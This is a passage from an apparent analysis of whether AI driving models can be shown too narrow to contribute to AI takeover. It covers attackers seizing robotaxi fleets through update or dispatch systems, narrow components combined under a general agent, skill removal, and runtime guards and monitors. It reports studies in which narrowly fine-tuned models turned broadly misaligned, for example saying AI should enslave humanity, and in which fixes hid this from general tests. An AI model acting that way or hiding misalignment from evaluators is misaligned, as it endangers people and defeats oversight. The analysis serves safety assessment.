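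The treaty also leaves a way around the exemption. A model that predates the treaty could be trained further without oversight, as long as the further training used less than 10²² FLOP. A company could take an existing frontier model, fine-tune it lightly for driving and put it in a car without asking the agency. Defenders of the treaty could fairly say that this creates no new danger, because the treaty allows people to go on using existing models anyway, but that doesn't show that the car's model is narrow.

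### Seizing a fleet

An argument that a driving system is incapable of takeover covers only the system's own actions. A person or another AI system could still use thousands of connected cars in an attack, and the driving model wouldn't need general abilities because the attacker would do the planning.

The harm an attacker could do depends on which connection they control. Someone who took over the dispatch system could send every car to the same few streets. The cars would still brake for pedestrians, but they could block an ambulance route, as robotaxis have already done without an attacker. Someone who impersonated remote staff could give cars false answers about what they were seeing. The most dangerous target is the software update system, because an attacker could use it to replace the driving software and remove its safety limits. One malicious update might reach thousands of cars,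 since Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles with the same faulty software.

Supporters of the low-risk view reply that this is a computer security problem. The danger would be the same if the cars ran on hand-written rules, and making the model less intelligent wouldn't reduce it. They can add that seizing a fleet would fall far short of AI takeover. The cars need charging and maintenance, people can immobilise them, and an attacker who caused terrible harm for a day still wouldn't control a government. An AI system able to carry out the seizure would also be dangerous without any cars, so that system most needs controlling.

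The reply works for the driving model, but the original claim was about driving systems, and an attacker who took over a fleet would gain physical force that a chatbot can't provide. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical computer systems before anyone has finished securing them. Fleets that expand during that period would give attackers more targets. An assessor would therefore need a second argument about who can command the cars and how many at once. Developers could support that argument by releasing updates to a few cars at a time, keeping the keys that authorise updates offline, and fitting brakes that work independently of the driving software.

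### Combining narrow systems

A driving model could also become part of a more general system. Aguirre and Drexler both expect developers to build broad capability by combining limited components, and both recommend it. In Aguirre's version, no component comes close to AGI, and only the whole is highly general and capable. If that is possible, showing that every component is narrow isn't enough to show that the whole system is narrow.

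A robotaxi service already uses one model to drive and dispatch software to choose where the cars go. The company could add a language model to talk to passengers and handle complaints, then let a general-purpose agent run the whole service, with authority to spend money, hire contractors and direct the cars. The driving model would be as narrow as before, but the combined system would have autonomy, generality and, if the agent were good enough, intelligence.

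Drexler replies that a collection of services doesn't automatically behave like one agent with one goal. The parts can have separate tasks and limited ways to communicate, and some can check the work of others. Aguirre likewise wants people to be able to monitor and understand how the components work together. Both answers depend on how designers combine the parts, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need further study.

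In the robotaxi example, the general-purpose agent is the component to worry about. An assessor could test that agent, limit its control over the cars and require a person to approve unusual orders, without reassessing the driving model's safety. But someone has to be responsible for assessing the agent and the cars together. An authority that approves a type of vehicle examines the car and its maker's procedures, and a fleet operator might connect the agent years after that approval.

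## Can driving skill be separated from a general model?

The argument that driving systems pose little risk of AI takeover is strongest for a model that has only learned to drive. A developer who wants a general-purpose model's knowledge of fires and police officers can still make that argument only by separating the driving skill from everything else the model knows. There are four ways to attempt this separation.

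The simplest way to build a model that can only drive is to train a new network on driving data alone, which leaves no other skills to remove. A developer can also fine-tune a general model on driving, which may cause it to lose skills that the new training doesn't use, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Another option is to distil a large model into a smaller student. A student that starts from random weights is trained only on driving, whereas one that starts from a small pretrained model also inherits that model's skills. Finally, a developer can remove the parts of a general model that driving doesn't use (pruning), or train the model further so that it loses particular skills (unlearning).

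### Learning a hard skill from narrow data

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building a model that is both strong and narrow. One is that a network may fail to learn a difficult skill unless it is also trained on easier ones. The paper demonstrates this with an artificial puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity.

Each puzzle consists of a row of switches and a row of data bits, which are 0s and 1s. Every switch stands for certain data bits, and the network has to discover which. It must then look at the data bits belonging to the switches that are on, and answer 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. In a small invented version, switch A stands for the first and third data bits, switch B stands for the second and fourth, and the data bits are 1 0 1 1:

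| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

A network that can already do the two simple tasks can do the combined one more easily by using their answers. The simple answers are 0 and 1. Only one of them is a 1, so the combined answer is 1.

The main experiment used four switches and 64 data bits, with four bits assigned to each switch. The composite task, with all four switches on, therefore depended on 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding most of the right bits doesn't help either, because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 still gets half the answers wrong.

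Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, usually in the first 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples, although they saw at least as many examples of it. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned more slowly from the mixture, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the results.

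If driving resembled this puzzle, the first route would fail and developers would have to start from something broader. But Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They cite self-driving cars as a case where developers can train a specialised model without a broad body of text.

The breadth that helped also consisted of simple tasks that were components of the composite one. The equivalent for a car would be practice at detecting cyclists or predicting when a pedestrian will step out, and a driving dataset contains plenty of examples of both. General text would be necessary only if driving had components that driving data rarely show, such as working out what a firefighter is trying to do.

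Developers' later work is partly consistent with the remark about self-driving cars. Waymo's research planners learned to predict traffic from driving data alone, and some systems without a language model do as well as language-based ones on the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark.

Waymo and NVIDIA have nonetheless added general-purpose models to their driving programmes, mainly to handle rare situations. So text is evidently unnecessary for ordinary driving, but whether rare situations require it is still an open question. General models can also learn some driving without becoming specialists. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), GPT-6 Astra steered a real Toyota round a low-speed cone course on its second attempt, though three other general models never got halfway.

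### Cutting the other skills out

The second obstacle is that a network doesn't store each skill in its own place. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of puzzles. Skill X combined three simple tasks, and skill Y combined three others. The researchers then tried to remove Y by pruning the networks while keeping X.

They removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the network's error on X changed. They then pruned the neurons that mattered least and trained the network on X for another 1,000 steps to recover lost performance. That is too little training to learn a composite skill from nothing, so any recovery had to come from what remained of the network after pruning.

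In many networks, a little retraining often brought back some ability at Y, even after the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing X. The two skills were entangled, meaning that they shared neurons. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate, and a network that has to represent more features than it has neurons may be forced to mix them. The amount of entanglement varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed Y permanently.

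A penalty called the group lasso made the separation much cleaner. For each neuron, it squares all the weights going in and out, adds them up and takes the square root. The training process then tries to minimise:

> error on X + λ × (sum of these square roots over all neurons)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5. Moving either neuron's weights 0.1 closer to zero lowers the sum by 0.1, so the pressure on a neuron doesn't ease off as it shrinks. A neuron that does nothing useful for X gets pushed all the way to zero, and X ends up concentrated in the neurons that remain.

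After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network without losing X, but they could no longer recover Y at any level of pruning. So a developer can remove one skill from a very small network and keep another.

They also compared pruning with distillation on more realistic tasks. One was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a network that knew all ten digits gave smaller networks from less data than distillation or training from scratch. Another was to predict the next token in files of Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, and retrained it briefly on Python. Reaching a given accuracy at a given size took much less data this way than distilling a new model from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

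Part of that advantage exists because the pruned model had already been through general pretraining, while the distilled ones were trained from scratch. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, and they didn't tune every model fully. More importantly for an assessor, they never tested what the pruned digit and language models could do outside the narrow task. The comparison shows that pruning is an efficient way to make a small model that is good at Python, but not whether that model lost other abilities, such as writing a letter.

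Once the researchers had retrained the language models, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the models had no separate set of Python neurons to isolate. A developer who hopes to find the driving neurons in a vision-language model may have the same trouble, though driving may not behave as Python does.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's abilities come from many separate, task-specific mechanisms or from a single general algorithm. If the mechanisms are separate, engineers should be able to extract the ones for driving, but if there is a single algorithm, a narrow model that is just as capable at driving may be very hard to make.

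### What driving models keep after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most common route in practice, and several groups have now measured what it does to a driving model's other skills. The cleanest comparison is in *AutoMoT* (2026), a study of a driving VLA, because it tests one vision-language model before and after training on two sets of driving questions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
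| Questions about driving scenes (LingoQA) | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| "What if" questions about driving plans (OmniDrive) | 18.2 | 67.8 |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| Simple charts (FigureQA) | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Counting objects (TallyQA) | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 89.3 | 50.2 |
| Questions from blind people about their photos (VizWiz) | 75.6 | 50.2 |

Fine-tuning caused large but uneven losses. The model became much worse at counting, a skill that can be useful in driving, but kept nearly all its ability in school science, which driving hardly requires. Fine-tuning doesn't remove skills according to how dangerous or irrelevant they are, so developers can't rely on it to make a model narrow, even when average scores fall sharply.

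Training a general model to drive can also remove the knowledge that was the reason for using it. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual road scenes, with objects such as geese, police officers and debris, and checked how many of the important objects each model mentioned. They divided each driving model's score by that of the general model it came from. By this measure, published driving models had kept between 30% and 74% of the original ability. Models trained on many driving datasets tended to keep more than those trained on one. The test measures road perception, so it provides little evidence about unrelated skills, but the results weaken the claim that a driving model keeps all the knowledge of the general model it came from.

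Developers regard forgetting as a defect and are getting better at preventing it. AutoMoT keeps its general model frozen and trains a separate part to act. For *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology mixed general picture-and-text examples into the driving data, at about 31% of the total. They then froze the shared model before training the part that plans a path. The model's average score on ten general tests fell from 67.40 to 66.41, and its average on five tests of spatial understanding rose slightly.

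They had a commercial reason as well as a safety one. Carmakers are starting to run the driving system and the cabin assistant on the same computer, and one model that can do both jobs is cheaper than two. A developer who wants one model for both jobs does not want to narrow the model's capabilities or the system's output.

Mixing in general data doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Actions as Language* (2025), a robotics paper, describes mixing as the most common effective remedy, but says that finding the right proportion takes many training runs. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Yu, Lian and colleagues trained general models to control robot arms and tested them on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. After training on robot data alone, one model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Training on equal amounts of robot and general data still led to a steep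 decline. The shared Qwen model may have forgotten less because it learned mainly to describe and locate what it saw, and wrote out the planned path as text when its training examples included one.

### Why a low score doesn't prove that a skill is gone

The near-zero POPE score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, since the questions are yes-or-no and guessing would score about 50%. The model might still have been able to tell whether an object was in the picture, so the score doesn't show that it had lost this ability completely.

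The same doubt applies to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. In the Qwen developers' tests, it averaged 14.65 on the ten general tests, against 55.13 for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, from the family it was built on. The developers counted invalid answers as zero, and they caution that its poor results on driving explanations may reflect trouble with instructions and input formats. On LingoQA, which accepts answers in free prose, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 64.0 and Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 59.6, so it can still answer questions in words, at least about roads. Some of its other skills have probably weakened too, but the average doesn't show how much of the gap comes from lost skills and how much from trouble with instructions and formats.

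Two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) introduces a model trained for robots and driving, and reports that its general abilities remained intact and improved in places. In the ten tests for *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, MiMo-Embodied averaged 26.53 and gave no valid answers on some. An assessor who saw only the second result might call the model narrow.

In another case, the skill is certainly still present. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model kept only 64.6% of its ability to notice rare objects, almost the same as the 64.3% it kept after ordinary fine-tuning of every weight. But deleting the added weights would restore the original model with all its skills, so the low score describes how the model behaves with the added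 weights in place.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses its skills as well as which skills survive. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The training examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humanity or giving violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

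According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

The control experiments matter most for driving. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's earlier paper, reports that training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user asked for the code for a computer security class. Narrow training alone is therefore not enough to cause misalignment, which seems to arise when the examples show a model doing something harmful without a good reason.

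Later studies found emergent misalignment outside code as well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in several domains and in reinforcement learning, and links it to patterns inside the model that correspond to a "toxic persona". A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data could reverse the misalignment.

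That remedy may be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common fixes, including later harmless training, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts that resembled the original training data. For a driving model, those prompts would be road scenes, so an assessor who asked it general questions in a chat window could get good answers and miss the problem.

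There appears to be no published test of emergent misalignment in a model that drives a car or controls a robot. Gulati and Raval (2026) report the nearest experiment in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist remarks. Another AI model then graded its answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmless) to 100. The worst of three answers to each question scored 70.71 on average for questions with pictures and 41.19 for questions in text alone. The original model scored 1.37 on the picture questions. When they trained fewer weights, the text score stayed close to zero while the picture score rose sharply, so a text-only test would have missed the change.

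This is very different from driving. Recordings of careful drivers are more like the secure code in the control experiment, and there is no particular reason to expect harm from them. But real recordings also include speeding, tailgating and rolling through stop signs. Reinforcement learning is another possible source of harm, since developers such as NVIDIA use rewards to improve driving. *Knowingly Wrong* lists studies in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their reward.

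A researcher could test this with few resources by fine-tuning one copy of a vision-language model on lawful driving and another on reckless driving, then asking both the same unrelated questions, with and without road scenes. The test needs the lawful copy as a control because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) stresses, the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. The paper's benchmark also compares eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, since two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

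### What an assessor could measure today

An assessor with access to both the general model and the driving model could start by giving them the same tests. The results are useful only if the assessor records invalid answers separately from wrong ones and tries several question formats before concluding that the driving model has lost a skill. If the driving model uses LoRA or a frozen backbone, the assessor should also test the backbone by itself, because anyone who copied the software would get the backbone.

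The choice of tests matters as much as the method. The driving studies above mostly used questions about pictures, and none measured hacking, persuasion or planning over weeks, which are the skills an inability argument has to rule out. A model could fail at counting objects and still write a working computer virus.

If a score is low, the assessor next tries to recover the skill by brief retraining, as Michaud and colleagues did with their pruned networks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general model solves 60% of a set of programming exercises and the driving model made from it solves 2%. The assessor retrains the driving model on 500 worked examples, and it then solves 45% of a fresh set. An untrained network of the same design, given the same 500 examples, solves none. The driving model can't have learned programming from so few examples, so it must have had most of the skill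 before retraining.

This sort of experiment is practical for models whose weights are available. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) retrained four driving models, including the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, on new recordings to teach them to follow passengers' instructions. The procedure would be much the same for programming exercises.

A failed attempt to recover a skill is better evidence than a low score, but it shows only that 500 examples and one training method weren't enough. Someone more determined might use 50,000. An assessor could therefore report how much retraining it takes to restore the skill, and compare that with how much training a new network needs to learn it. If the two amounts are about the same, the driving model gives a thief no advantage in acquiring that skill. The assessor would have to repeat the test for every skill of concern and after any update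 that changed the weights.

Much of this work is unnecessary for a network that began with random weights and was trained only on driving data. The same is true of a distilled student with that history, if its teacher supplied only trajectories and not written explanations. For such models, an assessor would learn more from the developer's training records than from a low score on a programming test.

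## Can guards and monitors confine a general model to driving?

A developer who can't show that a model has lost its other skills can leave the model as it is and restrict what the car does with its outputs. Usually this means putting a second, much simpler program between the model and the car's controls. An assessor can then examine the simple program closely and rely less on the model. This would suit a large VLA, whose behaviour in an untested situation is hard to predict.

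### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

For the invented robotaxi, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The driving model proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. A checker tests the trajectory against explicit limits, such as a minimum distance from the car ahead. It needs the positions and speeds of nearby objects to do this.
3. If the trajectory meets every limit, the car follows it.
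4. If it breaks a limit, the checker overrides the model and hands control to a simple fallback controller, which might brake in the lane.
5. The model regains control once the car is safely within the limits again. If that doesn't happen, the fallback brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

Engineers call one version of this the simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses a form in which the checker evaluates the car's present situation instead of the proposed trajectory. The checker switches to the fallback as soon as a safety condition fails, and back to the main system when the condition holds with some margin.

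The argument for safety then depends on the checker, the fallback and the information they receive. It would be the same whether the model was trained only on driving or on most of the web.

### A following distance that a computer can check

A checker needs limits precise enough for a program to test many times a second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of such limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where its view is limited, and avoid any crash it can without causing another.

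For the rule about hitting another car from behind, the minimum gap is:

> v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − v_f² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car travels while reacting and stopping, minus the distance the front car travels while stopping, or zero if the result is negative.

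Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose both cars are doing 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s²:

> 8.9 m + 0.3 m + 44.6 m − 20.0 m = about 34 m

If the gap falls below 34 metres, the rear car has half a second to react. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also covers cars heading towards each other in one lane, where both must brake.

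The proof draws a conclusion about the future from a check on present speeds and distances, but only if the condition about the other driver holds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that nobody can guarantee future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. If the robotaxi had to make the more cautious assumption that the car ahead could stop instantly, the 20 metres would no longer be subtracted and the gap would grow to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic couldn't flow normally under this assumption.

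The distance needed also depends on the condition of the road and the car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many things that change how hard a car can brake, including ice, slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes. If the robotaxi could brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it would need 49 metres instead of 34.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss some crashes, because it compares where the two cars come to rest and they might collide before then. Suppose a car doing 25 metres per second brakes at 8 m/s² behind one that is doing 15 metres per second and can brake at only 3 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car needs 39.1 metres to stop and the front car 37.5, so the formula requires a gap of less than 2 metres. But the rear car gains 10 metres on the front car before their speeds match. The original proof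 excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, so the researchers add a correction to cover it.

A guard like this can establish that the car's motion stays within stated limits, if the measurements are right and the assumptions hold, but not that the manoeuvre is sensible. A robotaxi could pass a stopped school bus while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle and person. An engineer could add a rule about school buses, but the checker would have to recognise the bus and read its signals, which is much harder to verify than arithmetic. The guard's response can also be wrong for the situation. The Cruise robotaxi that stopped halfway through a turn did roughly what a simple braking fallback would do.

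### Little trust in the model, much in the guard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for guards in general, starting from the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

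Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs well enough to be confident, before testing, that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers who are 95% confident of this can predict about ten times as many failure-free hours from the same test. They don't think anybody understands a neural network well enough to have such confidence, so they would trust the network as little as possible and rely on a conventionally engineered guard.

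Guards can work well if they don't need AI themselves. Suppose a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can check its position and steer it back. Likewise, a shuttle bus on a fenced track doesn't need sophisticated AI to deal with pedestrians and other traffic.

A robotaxi on a city street is harder to guard. To check a manoeuvre, the guard needs rules for how things move, which engineers can write down as physics and test. It also needs data on what is around the car at that moment, which usually comes from a neural network. If the network misses a pedestrian, a correct rule gives that pedestrian no protection.

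A guard that avoids neural networks must rely on cruder information, such as a radar signal that triggers emergency braking, and would miss many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing automatic brakes helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side-on collisions at intersections. They also mention robotaxis that got in the way of emergency crews without hitting anything, a problem that collision detection can't solve.

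They propose several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. A car could have the main driving model, a separate AI system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. In one of their examples, the main model identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat the box as an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The safety system, which also detects only an unidentified object, can change lanes before that happens. Because it uses AI, it can't provide strong assurance, but it makes abrupt emergency braking less frequent.

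Bloomfield and Rushby would also divide the ODD into very small ones, which Koopman and colleagues, who proposed the idea, call micro-ODDs. Each would have its own guard. In traffic, the guard could use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras with conventional software to look further ahead and slow the car. Engineers could also set the values in the RSS formula for each micro-ODD, so a car on dry tarmac wouldn't have to leave the gap needed on ice.

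The car then has to identify which micro-ODD it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby say only that it is "conceivable" that this task is simple enough for software to do without AI. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the uncertainty into this step. If the robotaxi selects the dry-road values on ice, the checker will approve a 34-metre gap that is much too short.

### When the guard and the model fail together

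Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar safety layers for typically relying on the same picture of the surroundings as the driving model. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, the model will plan a path through the pedestrian and the safety layer will approve it.

This could happen even when the sensors work, as a crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows. An Uber test car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never established where she was going. A checker that relied on this software could not have compared her path with the car's. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance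 for them.

A maker could give the guard its own sensors and network. Suppose the main system and the guard each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, one pedestrian in 100 million will be missed by both. But if one in ten of the main system's misses comes from a scene that also causes the guard to miss, one pedestrian in 100,000 will be missed by both, a thousand times as many.

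Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that failures are independent. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. General-purpose models could make this worse, since two networks fine-tuned from the same vision-language model may misinterpret the same scenes even if they use different cameras.

SimLingo, the VLA for which Yu and colleagues wrote a partial safety case, has to act as its own guard against dangerous instructions. The safety case's top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, assumes that it uses a camera as its sensor and that other road users behave randomly. Yu and colleagues support part of this claim with two reusable templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template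 but would not drive.

Yu and colleagues' procedure searches the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the most detailed claims. They report no new driving tests, so their work is more useful as a guide to what a developer must prove than as proof that SimLingo is safe. They defer ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, inconsistent perception, and the handling of uncertainty to later work.

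Whether an instruction is dangerous also depends on the scene. SimLingo can reject an instruction to reverse towards a person only if it has detected the person. If it hasn't, it may both accept the instruction and plan the manoeuvre. A separate sensor at the back of the car could block the manoeuvre without interpreting the passenger's words.

### A general model as the boundary monitor

Every guard described so far depends on knowing the conditions around the car, and some conditions are easy to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), a study of automated valet parking, defines heavy rain as 0.77 centimetres an hour or more and the thickest fog as visibility below 60 metres. The study's monitor feeds such measurements into a Bayesian network (a model that combines probabilities), which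 estimates how much to trust the car's object detector at that moment.

They also use software to learn ODD limits from simulated drives. As printed, two of the learned rules conflict. In otherwise identical conditions, one puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres an hour. An engineer can spot this conflict by reading the rules, but couldn't if the limits were hidden inside a neural network.

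Other conditions, such as worn lane markings or a sign that is hard to read, are harder to measure. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise them without special training. The researchers, most of them at Volkswagen, collected ten pictures of each of 232 road features and conditions and asked four models to identify them. They also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, a set of street scenes with fewer, more common categories.

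| Model | Found, 232 features and conditions | Found, street scenes | Share of detections that were correct, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 97.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 92.2% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91.4% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 93.7% | 46% |

The instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o found only 40% of the features and conditions when given a plain list of all 232, but 73% when the researchers divided the work among five expert roles and told it to reason step by step. This took over 24,000 tokens of instructions and five passes over the image for each picture. When GPT-4o was asked to identify the type of road first, and then only features that suited it, it found only 22%, because early mistakes affected later answers.

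Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a model to monitor the ODD on its own in a moving car. They recommend using these models to check routes in advance, when people can correct the mistakes. Each false alarm could also cause an unnecessary stop in dense traffic. The pictures of the 232 features and conditions mainly show daytime scenes, so the results are limited evidence about driving at night. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

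If a maker used such a monitor on the road, a general-purpose model would enforce the limits that keep the system to a narrow range of conditions. The reason for doing so is the one developers give for building VLAs, that recognising unusual conditions requires broad knowledge. But an assessor could no longer treat the ODD as a limit that works independently of the model. If the same backbone is used both to drive the car and to detect when fog is too thick, a single error could make the car drive badly and prevent the system from detecting that it should stop.

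### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Safety engineers may overlook an ODD monitor because it doesn't steer or brake. Under ISO 26262, they rate a fault by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The lowest rating, QM (quality management), means ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component rated QM can still create a hazard when nothing in it has broken.

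Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, give the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A car is on a similar road near a motorway, and its perception software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate severity and controllability at 2 on scales from 0 to 3, and exposure at 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Under ISO 26262, these ratings give a result of QM (quality management). ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in working systems, still requires them to assess the remaining risk.

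They assume this risk is too high and don't measure it, so the example shows how a hazard could be overlooked, but not how often it would hurt anyone. Their rating also relies partly on the driver, who is responsible at Level 2 for using the feature in the right place. Without a driver, the hazard would be harder to control, and raising the controllability score to 3 in their table changes the rating from QM to the lowest of the four safety levels.

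To reduce the risk, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the monitor combine GPS, cameras and radar. They suggest it should be right about the ODD at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. The second requirement is far stricter. They propose five checks a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 mistakes. An assessor who saw only the 99% figure could approve a monitor that was wrong every 20 seconds on average.

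### Outputs other than steering

A guard that checks trajectories, for example with a following-distance formula, limits how the car moves but not what a VLA could do through a cabin speaker or a data link.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that building a system for one function can protect against some of the underlying model's other abilities. Their example is a medical adviser, which does not need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons and should be unable to. A robotaxi's equivalent is an interface that accepts a short list of accelerations and curvatures from the model and discards everything else. Engineers can verify this interface without AI, since it only has to check the format and range of the numbers. If the model has no other connections, the interface makes the system's output narrow.

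If the model also talks to passengers, its speech needs a separate guard, which would probably have to use AI to understand the conversation. Neither this guard nor the one on its driving narrows the model's capabilities.

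## What road mileage proves, and for which conditions

Road mileage shows how a fleet has actually driven, whereas a safety case or a guard gives reasons to expect safe driving. Mileage is the strongest evidence that an assessor can measure driving skill without testing what else the model knows.

### What event-free miles can show

Suppose a fleet covers n miles without a particular event, such as a fatal crash. If the true rate is r events per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without an event is 1 − r. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of getting through all n miles is:

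> (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−r × n)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run this good would happen only one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives r × n = 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), so:

> 95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

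A single death would raise the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n and the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They conclude that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

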